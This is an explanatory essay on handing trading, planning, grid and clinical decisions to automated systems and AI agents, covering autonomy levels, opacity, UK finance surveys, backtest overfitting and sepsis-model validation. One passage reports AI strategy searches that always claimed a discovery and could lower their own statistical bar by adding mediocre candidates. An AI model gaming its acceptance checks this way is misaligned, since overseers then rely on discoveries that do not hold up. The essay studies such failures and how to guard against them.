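# Handing trading, urban planning, energy and medical decisions to automated systems, and the loss of human understanding of them

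## What it means to hand a decision to a machine and stop understanding it

Banks, planning authorities, grid operators and hospitals rely on software for decisions their staff used to make, such as which shares to sell, which site to build on, which power line to relieve and which patient to see first. Delegation means letting an automated system recommend, make or carry out such a decision. The operator is the trader, planning officer, grid controller or clinician who runs the system, or the organisation they work for, and still has to answer for the result. Often the model is opaque, meaning that the operator cannot follow how it got from its inputs to its output, either because it is too complex or because its supplier keeps it secret. A readable model, such as a short table that adds up points for age, pulse and blood pressure, is simple enough for a person to trace each output back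 to the inputs.

Handing decisions to machines began decades before today's AI. In the 1960s, electricity companies gave digital computers the job of dividing load among power stations, at about the time that city planners took up computer models of land use and traffic. The New York Stock Exchange began passing small orders electronically in 1976, and program trading, in which a computer sends out orders for a whole basket of shares at once, spread in the 1980s. In 1981, intensive-care doctors got APACHE, a score that estimates how ill a patient is from their measurements. People wrote the rules for all of these systems. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a mostly military paper, dates decision-support systems to the 1970s and describes the early ones as intricate decision trees that developers gradually enriched with expert knowledge. Machine learning then shifted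 the work from writing rules to training a model on data. In *Agents of change*, a June 2026 speech, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden describes more recent developments: systems that created content on request from around 2020, systems explicitly trained to reason from late 2024, and now AI agents, which carry out a chain of actions towards a goal with little or no approval of each step.

### The steps of delegation

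Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have ranked automation by degree since Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea vehicles. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the development of such scales from that one through the levels of driving automation to AI agents. Four levels are enough for trading, planning, energy and medicine: a system may recommend an action, act within fixed rules, act unless somebody stops it, or act alone. If a power line is about to carry too much current, for example, a system at the first level recommends a response, while a system at the fourth responds alone.

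GridOptions, described in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025), already makes recommendations for this case. It is one of the first AI-based decision-support tools in the control room of a transmission operator. It looks up to 24 hours ahead, computes several plans for avoiding the overload, and lists the advantages and disadvantages of each. A controller picks one and carries it out. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and executing it. By that division, the software has taken over much of the analysis and part of the choice. The controller still makes the decision, but the software determines which plans appear on the screen. It does not show plans that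 its search missed, and the version described in the 2025 paper has no way for controllers to enter a plan of their own and compare it with the others.

Suppose engineers write a list of permitted switching actions and let the software carry out any of them once the line passes 95% of its rated load (GridOptions does not do this). The software then decides each case, while the engineers control the list and decide anything outside it. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), on AI in critical infrastructure, has a similar category, in which people define the goals, limits and rules of engagement and leave the rest to the system. How much the system decides depends on how specific the rules are. If they name the action for each load, the software only has to carry it out, but it must choose how to prevent overloads when the rules merely forbid them.

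Some systems act unless a person stops them. For example, the software may announce a switching action and carry it out after sixty seconds unless the controller cancels it. Engineers call this having a human on the loop, as opposed to a human in the loop, who must explicitly approve an action before the system takes it. If the controller doesn't cancel, the action goes ahead whether or not they have checked it. Their veto is useful only if they can tell within the sixty seconds that the action is wrong.

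When a system acts alone, a person sets the goal beforehand and has little left to do afterwards. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) rank agents by what the user still does. At the top level, the user reads activity logs and holds an emergency off-switch. They doubt that this level is worth the risk in most cases, but they allow for exceptions, such as a closed test environment or a problem so complex that a person who intervened would introduce errors the agent would have avoided.

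One level below, Feng and colleagues place the agent that consults its user only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential, which is how people often picture a supervised agent. This is less safe than it looks, because the agent judges which actions are consequential, so the user hands over the decision about when to ask along with the work. Feng and colleagues also point out that if one simple approval is all that separates an agent from a dangerous result, its risks are similar to those of an agent that needs no approval.

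The names of automation levels are a poor guide to how much control people have given up. In what Leyli-abadi and colleagues call full AI-based control, an operator still strings automatic functions together and must be able to step in when one fails. Shneiderman (2020) objected that a one-dimensional scale only represents situations where more automation means less human control, and he noted that Sheridan himself was surprised by how seriously people had taken the published levels. Such scales also leave out what the system has access to. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs all day without supervision but can only call a calculator, so it has a great deal of autonomy but can do little harm.

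Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as a choice developers make separately from its capability, since they can tell even a very capable agent to ask before every action. Developers do have this choice, but the speed and volume of agents' actions make it harder to have a person approve each one. The Bank of England's Breeden told central bankers that firms probably cannot rely on a person to check everything an agent does, according to CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*. Most agents in British finance still only recommend actions, according to the regulators' survey described in Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). But firms are moving to systems that take actions themselves, according to *The Mills Review* by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their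 customers and markets.

### Predicting, explaining and correcting

Someone who claims to understand a system may mean that they can predict what it will do, explain why it did something, or correct it when it is wrong. With simple tools, people who can do one of these can do the others, so they rarely distinguish between them. Two hypothetical trading rules show how someone can have some of these abilities without the others.

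A trader writes the first rule herself: hold a share whenever its average closing price over the last 5 days is above its average over the last 20, and otherwise stay out. Let p be tomorrow's close, A the sum of the last 4 closes and B the sum of the last 19. The rule buys if

(A + p)/5 > (B + p)/20, which rearranges to p > (B − 4A)/3.

If the share closed at 100 for fifteen days and then at 98 for four, the last four closes add up to 392 (A) and all nineteen to 1,892 (B), so the rule buys only if tomorrow's close is above 108. The trader can calculate this threshold exactly and explain why the rule bought. If it trades too often, she can lengthen the 20 days to 40 and work out the new threshold before risking any money.

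The other rule is learned. A training program has fitted a model with 300 inputs and a few million adjustable numbers to ten years of market data, and the model also outputs "buy" or "stay out". After watching it for a year, the trader may predict its output quite well, perhaps nine days in ten, because it tends to buy after sharp falls on heavy volume. But she cannot explain why it bought on Tuesday. She has noticed a pattern without knowing its cause, so she cannot tell which days will be exceptions. She can switch the model off, or cap what it may hold, without knowing how it works. Fixing it is much harder, because retraining it to correct Tuesday's mistake changes the same few million numbers that produced all the good trades, and she has to test the whole model again.

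Even with the hand-written rule, the trader could lose one ability and keep the others. If the rule came locked inside a supplier's product, with the formula printed in the manual, she could predict and explain every trade but not change any. If her orders were large enough to move the closing price, she could explain each trade afterwards but not predict the next, because p would depend on her own buying and on how others reacted to it.

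A person can approve an output without any of these abilities. This is a problem for human review, in which a person must approve, or may overrule, each output before it takes effect. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, argues from the case of coding agents that a person who understands nothing about an output can fully satisfy a rule that requires only a yes or a no. He wants every consequential choice to be recorded with the condition that would have reversed it. Suppose an agent reports that it kept the newer of two versions of a file. If it adds that the older one still referred to a component that no longer exists, a reviewer can restore the component and see whether the agent now chooses differently. Lumbroso turns this into a score based on how well a second reader, given the record, predicts what the agent will do when someone changes a condition.

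The test is attractive because it grades an explanation by the predictions it supports, so a fluent but empty one ought to do badly. Whether it works outside software projects is unknown. Lumbroso's main cases are his own and self-reported, and he offers them as illustrations. One shows how far correction can go without much explanation. He had AI systems build a mobile application in a programming language that he never needed to read. He could check whether the app did what he wanted, and he sent back corrections with reasons, such as that the text was too small for a screen people must read at a glance. He could read and dispute the reasons for the technical choices, but somebody else would have had to verify them.

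Some practitioners think operators can do without explanations of complex models. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants from regulated firms considered the traditional emphasis on how a model's inputs map to its outputs no longer tenable or fully effective. They wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and guardrails around outcomes. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, an essay in defence of American mathematics, argues instead that every sophisticated system eventually fails in a way its designers did not foresee, and that somebody then has to trace the failure from the inside. The disagreement seems to depend on what failures look like. If they resemble the cases that someone thought to test, prediction and an off-switch will help a great deal. If they do not, the operator may be able to stop the system without knowing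 whether it is safe to restart.

The reasoning of the people whom machines replace is not always clear either. Lumbroso cites a study of felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges given identical risk scores used their discretion in racially patterned ways. The rules did not require judges to record their reasons in a form that a third party could assess, and only later statistical analysis across cases revealed the pattern. A model is easier to check in this one respect, because an auditor with access can rerun a case with a single detail changed. But a hidden fault in a model can recur in every case it handles, whereas judges at least differ from one another.

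### Where the understanding goes

The sociologist Jenna Burrell gave what has become the usual account of opacity in *How the machine "thinks"* (2016), which describes three kinds. Some systems are opaque because a company or a state keeps them secret. Some are opaque to most people because reading code is a specialist skill. Others remain opaque even to specialists who can read all the code, because a learned model works with so many inputs and internal values at once that its operation does not match the way people reason. These kinds of opacity need different remedies. Disclosure deals with secrecy, and training or hiring deals with lack of skill, but neither helps much with scale. The trader in the example could publish all her few million numbers without helping anyone understand what happened on Tuesday.

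Whether people can understand a neural network depends partly on their skill and partly on the network's size. Park describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small network on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock face, then worked out how it did the calculation. The network had learned to turn addition into rotation around a circle, rather than memorising the answers. It did this using Fourier transforms, a standard tool for breaking a signal into waves, and the researchers could decode the method only because they recognised Fourier structure. But this was a toy network, and today's leading models are many orders of magnitude larger.

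Burrell's account needs an addition for organisations that buy their systems. Even if a supplier is willing to explain its model, the people who understand it work for a different company from the one accountable for the decision. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members of this public-private forum discussed firms' limited visibility of model design, performance changes and update schedules, and vendors' habit of introducing changes at short notice. Such changes particularly damage an operator's ability to predict the system, because a year of watching the old version may be little guide to the new one.

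Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that British financial firms reported in the 2026 survey and 53% of the high-materiality ones, according to Lewis Silkin, and both shares had risen since 2024. In the 2024 survey, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used. techUK's *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption* describes this problem as particularly acute for third-party systems. Firms assessed their own understanding, so the 46% leaves out any that wrongly believed they understood their systems.

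Finally, operators can lose understanding even when each system is readable. Say that firm A's rule sells when a share has fallen 2% in a day, and firm B's sells at 3%. Bad news takes the price down 2%, firm A's selling takes the fall to 3%, and firm B's selling takes it to the threshold in another firm's rule. Each firm can fully explain its own sale, but none could have predicted the slide from its own rule because none can see the others'. Learned models and agents can produce the same effect with less warning. According to CNA's report of her speech, Breeden is concerned that agents which respond similarly to the same triggers could amplify volatility when markets are already under stress. When many systems respond to one signal by taking the same action at once, this is called herding. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's Financial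 Policy Committee returned to the question in November 2026 and looked at agents interacting across institutions as well as agents reacting to similar information. The consortium's members thought that speed, autonomy and shared dependencies could make systems fail together even when their underlying models are different. No single operator can correct the problem, because switching off its own rule removes only one seller.

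## Deciding what to hand over, and how much has been handed over so far

Organisations delegate decisions mainly because software is faster or cheaper than people, handles more cases, or makes fewer mistakes. A market maker, a firm that constantly offers to buy and sell the same share, has to change its prices within thousandths of a second when the market moves, or faster traders will trade with it at the old prices. In hospitals the problem is volume, because no ward can have a doctor reading every patient's measurements all night. In finance much of the attraction is cost. British firms rated efficiency, automation and productivity as AI's greatest current benefits in the regulators' latest survey, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

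Evidence that formulas can predict more accurately than experts predates modern machine learning. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies that compared experts' predictions about health and behaviour with those of a formula or statistical table. The mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, while the experts' predictions were substantially better in 6–16%. This is a good reason to hand over the prediction, but somebody still has to decide how to act on it.

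Firms also delegate because their rivals have. Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) quotes Jessica Rusu, chief data officer of the Financial Conduct Authority, who says the new risks of AI agents come mainly from how fast they can act. A rival's decision to delegate is weak evidence that doing so is safe, particularly where mistakes take years to show.

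### Five questions to ask about a decision

Before delegating a decision, an organisation should ask how fast somebody must act, whether anyone can undo the action, how soon an error will show, how much harm it would do, and whether a person can still do the task if the system fails.

When a system must act faster than a person can read a screen, nobody can approve each action, so people can only set limits in advance. When there is more time, a person can check the action, and the organisation has to decide whether the check is worth paying for. Being able to undo an action helps only if someone notices the error in time. A system that makes 200 decisions a day and gets 1% of them wrong, at £500 per error, loses £1,000 a day. If errors show within a day, the organisation can stop the system after losing about £1,000, but if they take 90 days to show, it will have lost £90,000 by then.

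The table applies the questions to the price a market maker quotes, an English householder's planning application for a loft extension, a hospital alarm for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), and the output of a power station.

| | Market-making quote | Loft extension | Sepsis alarm | Generator's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How fast must somebody act? | Within thousandths of a second | Within weeks; councils normally have eight | Within minutes to a few hours | Within seconds to balance the grid, minutes to follow a schedule |
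| Can anyone undo the action? | The firm can cancel a quote, but a completed trade usually stands | An applicant can appeal against a refusal; revoking a permission means paying compensation, and few people take down a finished roof | Doctors can stop a treatment but cannot recover lost hours | Usually, by raising or lowering output again, but not after damage or a blackout |
| How soon does an error show? | Seconds to minutes, in the firm's profits | At once to a refused applicant; perhaps only after building to a neighbour | Hours to days | Seconds, in the grid's frequency |
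| What does an error cost? | Little for one quote, possibly the whole firm for thousands | Money for the applicant, or light and privacy for a neighbour | Unneeded antibiotics, or a death | Usually some extra fuel, rarely a blackout |
| Can a person still do the task? | Only more slowly, at more cautious prices | Yes | Yes, if staff still look for the signs themselves | They can set the schedule, but not make every small correction |

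Market makers' quotes and generators' small corrections both happen too fast for people to approve each one, but a bad quote is riskier. If a generator produces slightly too much, the grid's frequency rises and the next correction can bring the output down again. A bad quote may become a trade that the firm has to honour, and the same fault may produce thousands more before anyone notices. The market maker therefore relies more on limits to its total position and losses.

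The loft extension is the easiest case to keep a person in, because a planning officer's check takes up little of the eight weeks. Judged by the five questions, refusals seem safer to automate than approvals, because a refused applicant knows at once and can appeal, while a neighbour may not grasp what an approval means until the roof goes up. Many people would rather automate approvals, since an applicant refused by a machine has a claim to reasons. The five questions don't cover that claim, so they aren't enough to decide the matter.

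A sepsis alarm combines two levels of delegation. When it rings, it recommends that a clinician check the patient, and the clinician decides. But staff who rely on it to tell them whom to check have also let it decide which patients not to check, since they get no recommendation to review when it stays silent. Its makers may still describe it as decision support. Missed cases are also the more harmful errors, so a hospital needs to assess separately how much it has delegated when the alarm rings and when it doesn't.

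### Scoring a whole job

Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, offer a more formal procedure. The three work at the AI lab of Santander, the Spanish bank, and their protocol covers whole jobs or tasks that people do now. A job passes through five gates in order. Automation must first bring a net benefit of at least 15%. The analyst then gives the job four risk scores between 0 and 1, and a score of 0.70 or more fails the gate:

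- **Tacit knowledge:** would the organisation lose judgement that it cannot write down?
- **Resilience:** would it lose its means of coping when systems fail?
- **Regulation:** might a regulator later make it bring people back?
- **Trust:** would customers and staff lose confidence in it?

If a job fails on benefit, knowledge or resilience, a person keeps it. If it fails on regulation, AI does the work under human supervision, and if it fails on trust, AI assists while a person decides. A job that passes all five gates must also score below 0.60 on a weighted average of the four risks, so a job that scores 0.65 on every risk would fail even if it passed every gate.

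Rodríguez Arias and colleagues apply the gates to four invented office jobs, each with a net benefit of 50%, so a cost-benefit calculation alone would justify automating all four. They find invoice entry safe to automate. A person keeps sorting urgent computer failures, which scores 0.82 on resilience, and reviewing major software designs, which scores 0.80 on tacit knowledge. Managers' coaching scores 0.83 on trust, so the coach gets AI assistance but still decides.

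The protocol works less well for the four cases in the table. It has inputs for how severe an error is and whether a manual fallback exists, but none for how fast somebody must act, whether anyone can undo a single action, or how long an error stays hidden. Its "reversal cost" refers to what it takes to bring back human oversight, not what it takes to reverse one bad decision.

Take the second-by-second control of a generator. The resilience formula is

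risk = 0.35 × recovery + 0.35 × adversarial + 0.30 × correlation.

A task with no manual fallback and no tolerable downtime scores 1 for recovery. If it involves neither spotting new threats nor passing cases to a person, its adversarial term is 0.47, and if four other automated systems depend on it, its correlation term is 0.8. The total is 0.76, so the protocol would reserve the task for a person even though it is too fast for anyone to do. With three dependent systems instead of four, the total falls just below 0.70 and the task is no longer reserved. The lack of a manual fallback is a good reason for caution about automating work that people do today, but it doesn't justify assigning them work that is too fast for them.

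The protocol gives the opposite result for a loft extension. If the task is well documented, one application in five is an exception, a manual fallback exists, two days of downtime are tolerable and the other answers are middling, the weighted average is about 0.33. The protocol then recommends full automation, even if the analyst records that the law requires human oversight. A large part of the regulatory score depends on whether the job involves credit decisions, a criterion that belongs to banking. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues give a British loan approval 0.85. A sepsis alarm with the same regulators, legal duty of oversight and reversal cost gets 0.62 and passes the regulatory gate because it does not involve credit decisions.

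One input also seems to have the wrong sign. The paper justifies the resilience score by arguing that people catch new problems that automated systems miss, but its formula calculates a lower risk from automating a job if the person doing it detects new threats.

Some of these faults are easy to fix. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues tell other industries to recalibrate the weights and let them add inputs. They also acknowledge that colleagues in one lab agreed on the numbers, that they have no validation results yet, and that nobody has measured whether two analysts would fill in the form the same way. Such differences could matter because, as the generator example shows, a lot can depend on one answer.

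The most useful part of the paper may be its measure of "automation debt", the share of a process's working time that has been automated. In its example, a loan passes through five steps of about equal length: scanning documents, checking identity, fetching a credit record, scoring the applicant and producing an offer. Each step may be safe to automate alone. Automating all five brings the share to 1.00 and sets off a warning, whose threshold is 0.80, because nobody remains who could take over. If a regulator requires a person to supervise the scoring, the share is 0.80, still at the threshold, but the warning disappears. That exception looks too generous, because a supervisor who approves whatever appears on the screen would cancel the warning as well as one who could run the process by hand.

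Few firms need a formula this elaborate, but they need to decide what to hand over before they install anything. In its October 2026 review of practice, the FCA asks firms to set a clear risk appetite for where and how they use AI, according to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. The regulator found that some firms had deployed tools before adding governance, which left staff with no clear way to challenge a decision when problems arose.

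### What financial firms have handed over

The most detailed recent count is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the FCA published on 26 October. Of its 196 respondents, 86% use AI, up from 75% in the 2024 survey and 58% in 2022. The full questionnaire, which included detailed questions about agents, was completed by 105 of them.

DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) groups the 105 firms by how autonomous their agents are. Of these firms, 80% have agents that support people's decisions, 46% have agents that act within predefined rules, and 22% have agents that need approval only for certain actions. Just 2% have broadly autonomous agents, which start and finish actions with little human involvement at the time. The figures add up to more than 100% because one firm can appear at several levels. If all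 105 answered, 2% is about two firms.

These figures are shares of firms, so they don't measure what share of decisions machines make. A bank with one experimental agent counts as much as a bank with hundreds. According to Lewis Silkin's summary, the ten firms with the most AI reported 43% of all systems and 62% of those rated highly material, meaning most important to the business. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* also reports a figure of 2% from the 2024 survey, but that was the share of AI uses with fully autonomous decision-making. The matching numbers therefore don't show that the level of autonomy did not change.

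Firms are most reluctant to let agents move money or make decisions about customers. DIGIT reports that no more than 9% expect to have agents executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes within a year, including those that already do. For automated messages to customers, 34% expect to use agents within a year, up from 16% now. The 9% covers only AI agents, so it doesn't show how many trades people place. Conventional trading algorithms have sent orders for decades without a person approving each one, as the market maker's do.

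Operations and IT account for about 31% of AI systems at these firms, and no other area accounts for more than 11%, according to *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026). Firms rated more systems as highly material than in 2024, but the share of such systems fell from 16% to about 7% because firms added minor systems even faster.

Understanding depends heavily on who built the system. For important systems developed in-house, 77% of respondents cite deep technical knowledge, compared with 24% for systems bought from suppliers. For bought systems, 81% rely on suppliers' assurances and contracts, which will not help a bank's staff recognise a failure, though a contract may let the bank recover money afterwards. Wraight reports that 54% of firms had difficulty applying their usual rules for managing model risk to suppliers' models.

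Controls are also stronger before launch than after it. DIGIT reports that 94% of the full-survey respondents have firm-wide AI policies, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and similar shares reported periodic review and tests for leaks of confidential data. Checks after launch matter more when suppliers change models automatically or at short notice, because the firm may no longer be running the system it tested. According to Lewis Silkin, negotiations with suppliers increasingly cover model updates and how to manage them. A contractual right to notice is useful, but someone still has to repeat the tests when the model changes.

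The regulators warn, according to Legal 500, that the respondents and the questions changed between surveys, so the rise from 75% to 86% may partly reflect who answered. They also say that the results describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector. Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) notes that the survey was voluntary. Firms with something to report may therefore have been more willing to respond. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a different government survey, which found in early 2025 that only 21% of finance and real-estate firms had adopted AI. The plan attributes high adoption mainly to larger firms. The 21% figure and the regulators' 75% from 2024 could both be accurate for different groups of firms.

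Estimates of agent use outside this survey vary even more, largely because they count different things:

- **Worldwide:** CNA reports from a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance that 52% of finance firms already use agentic AI. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* describes over half the firms in that survey as experimenting, and only about 21% as past the pilot stage.
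- **Hong Kong:** 30% of institutions use agents and 25% are piloting them, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業*. The securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial groups and their 78 licensed local affiliates in July and August 2026. Some of the agents do trading-related work.
- **An industry group's count:** the Cloud Security Alliance found that 62% of financial firms have deployed agents and that 93% of those give them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. That makes about 58% of all the firms it surveyed.

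The Alliance's 58% and the British 2% almost certainly measure different things. An agent that files routine documents without asking might count as autonomous in one survey and as following predefined rules in the other. The British figures are more useful for judging how much firms have delegated because they separate levels of autonomy, but they rely on each firm's description of its own agents.

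Firms' own caution may explain some of the gap between having agents and letting them act. Participants in the Bank of England's roundtables said that risk departments approach AI cautiously, which may delay its deployment. The participants disagreed about whether the delay was good. HK01 reports that Hong Kong's regulator wants controls to match an application's authority and potential impact, but does not require human approval of every output.

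### Medicine, planning and energy

Predictive software is already common in American medicine. The US government's health-technology office reported in 2025 that 71% of non-federal acute-care hospitals used predictive AI linked to their patient records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. An American Medical Association survey found that 66% of doctors used some form of AI in 2024, up from 38% in 2023, but its definition included tools that write notes or translate. Neither figure separates systems that suggest a diagnosis from systems that make one, so neither can be compared with the British survey's four levels.

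Some systems decide without a clinician. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. It is used in primary-care clinics, and its result is either a referral to a specialist or another screening in a year. No doctor has to interpret the image. In the trial behind the authorisation, it detected 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others. The disease usually progresses slowly, so the next screening can still catch a missed case, but the error may go unnoticed for a year.

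Utah went further in January 2026 by announcing a trial in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews some prescriptions for chronic conditions. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and after that the system can issue them without a doctor approving each one. A renewal is easier to delegate than a first prescription because a doctor has already chosen the drug and the patient has already taken it, but the system has to detect whether anything has changed since then.

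In urban planning, the clearest examples of decisions handed to software are narrow technical permits. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory developed SolarAPP+, which checks a rooftop solar design against building and electrical codes and can issue a permit immediately if the design complies. A 2022 California law requires most cities and counties to offer this kind of automatic permitting. An inspector still visits after installation, so there is a good chance of finding an error while the installer can fix it. The program applies written rules, and an official can read the rule that blocked an application.

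Decisions on loft extensions often depend on judgements about a neighbour's light or the look of a street, which are harder to write down as rules. England's new planning tools mostly prepare material for planning officers, who still make the decision. The regular planning statistics for England cover how many applications councils grant and how long they take to decide, but not how often software recommended the outcome, so they can't be used to measure how far officers follow its recommendations.

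Electricity grid operators automated much of their routine control long before anyone surveyed the use of AI. In Texas, the grid operator's software works out the cheapest safe combination of power stations about every five minutes and sends each one a target. A faster control system makes corrections every few seconds. People set the rules and can intervene, but they do not approve each instruction. A count of AI systems would leave out most of this automation because it is conventional optimisation and control engineering, but would include newer tools such as GridOptions, which only proposes plans to a human controller.

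## Testing a system whose workings nobody can follow

An operator who cannot follow a model's reasoning can still check how often its outputs are right. Testers usually try the model first on data not used to build it, then on cases from the place that will use it, then alongside current practice without acting on its outputs, and then in a randomised trial. They keep checking it once it is in service. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of AI for choosing heart drugs, recommends much the same order, with an extra stage for studying how clinicians use the tool. The later tests cost more but catch faults that the earlier ones cannot.

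### Held-out data

The easiest test is to set aside part of the data before building the model and see how well the model predicts it. A model that has only memorised its training cases will do badly. But the held-out cases usually come from the same hospitals or markets and the same years as the training data, and the same people labelled them, so the test won't reveal any fault the two sets share.

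Held-out data also becomes less reliable as a test each time somebody uses it to choose between models. This is a particular problem in trading, where a computer can backtest thousands of strategies by simulating them on past prices. Firms usually judge the results by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of the returns and scaled to a year. A worthless strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but the ratio measured on one year of data varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. The best of many worthless strategies can therefore look excellent.

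Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, work out how excellent. If someone tries N independent worthless strategies on y years of data, the best Sharpe ratio they should expect to see is about

(1/√y) × [(1 − γ) Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))],

where γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Z⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With 1,000 strategies and one year, the two Z⁻¹ terms are 3.09 and 3.38, and the answer is 0.423 × 3.09 + 0.577 × 3.38 = 3.26. A real Sharpe ratio of 3.26 would be outstanding. Even ten tries should produce a best of 1.57. Longer histories help, but slowly: it takes more than ten years of data to bring the expected best of 1,000 down to 1.

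The correction is to compare the winner with this lucky best instead of zero. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) turns the comparison into a probability and also adjusts for returns that don't follow a normal curve. Suppose the winner of the 1,000 had a Sharpe ratio of 3.5 over the year. That is only 0.24 standard errors above the lucky best, although 3.5 standard errors above zero looks conclusive. If returns are normal, its deflated Sharpe ratio is about 0.59, below the usual pass mark of 0.95. It would have needed a Sharpe ratio of nearly 5 to pass.

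This correction is still needed when a researcher tests strategies on a held-out year. If the researcher drops each strategy that fails on that year and tries another, the year has become part of the search. The correction also depends on an accurate count of the attempts, which analysts rarely report, as Bailey and colleagues complain.

Even a full count of the strategies tried can mislead, because many are near-copies of each other. In *Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026), AI models searched for trading strategies, and a hundred candidates amounted to only 6 to 8 independent ones. By the formula, the best annual Sharpe ratio expected from luck alone on one year of data is about 2.5 for a hundred independent strategies and 1.4 for seven.

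Gençay also built the correction into the search, so that the AI could accept a strategy only if it scored higher than the best result expected from luck, given the search so far. Of 37 such searches, 36 ended without a discovery, while the AI reported a strategy in all 16 searches without the rule. On later data, Gençay could not distinguish the Sharpe ratio of any group's chosen strategies from zero. The bar for acceptance rises with the number of candidates tried and the spread of their scores. A search can therefore lower it by adding mediocre candidates, since each one barely raises the count but narrows the spread. Gençay's remedies are a minimum value for the spread and a bar that can never fall.

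Language models pose a further problem because their training data may cover the test period. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) cites work by Benhenda in which models recalled past S&P 500 prices exactly. Removing names from the test material is not enough. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues gave commercial models news stories with company names, people and dates removed, and the models still picked the right company out of four in 62–74% of cases, against a baseline of 28%.

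Dehkordi and colleagues also ran the strictest kind of held-out test. They set aside the price data for January to July 2026, fixed their analysis in advance, and opened the data once. In the last quarter of 2025, the forecasts of a model they had trained themselves had a daily correlation of 0.065 with share-price moves. On the held-out data the correlation was 0.020, which could be chance. Trading conditions they had picked on the 2025 data, some with Sharpe ratios as high as 6.8, also failed on the held-out data.

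Strategies that firms sell show a similar decline. According to *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (2026), their average volatility-adjusted return fell from 4.1% in the twelve months before launch to 1.0% in the twelve months after. Overfitting is probably not the whole explanation, because competitors may have copied some of the strategies and markets may have changed.

### Validation at the site of use

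A model can pass a fair test on data held out from its training and still fail in the hospital that buys it. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of patient-record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. Karandeep Singh and his colleagues measured an AUC of 0.63 on their own hospital's patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021).

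Their data covered 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552, or about 7%, involved sepsis. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%). It missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases and caught 843, a sensitivity of 33%. The share of alerts that were right is therefore

(share with sepsis × sensitivity) ÷ share with an alert = 0.066 × 0.33 ÷ 0.181 ≈ 0.12,

or about one in eight. The main reason is that sepsis is uncommon. The model wrongly flagged 17% of the patients without sepsis, but there were 14 of them for every patient who had it. On a ward where half the patients had sepsis, the same model with the same error rates would be right in about two alerts out of three. A hospital therefore can't work out how many false alarms it will get from a supplier's figures for sensitivity and specificity alone. It also needs to know how common sepsis is among its own patients.

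Singh attributed the gap between 0.63 and Epic's own figures to how sepsis cases were labeled. Epic's developers had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned partly to predict what doctors had already noticed, and testing it on held-out cases with the same labels would have raised its score for doing so. Only 7% of the sepsis patients were both flagged by the model and given antibiotics late, and these are the patients an alarm could help most. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the two sides defined sepsis differently.

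Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 that hospitals can tune to their own past patients, and it is clearly better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13–26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7–14% for the old one.

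Hospitals have as much reason to test the model locally as they did in 2021. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory, in Atlanta, needed 37, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far too many alarms or miss most of its cases. The 60% also excludes patients who already met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before the blood count the model needs was available. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model caught at most about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

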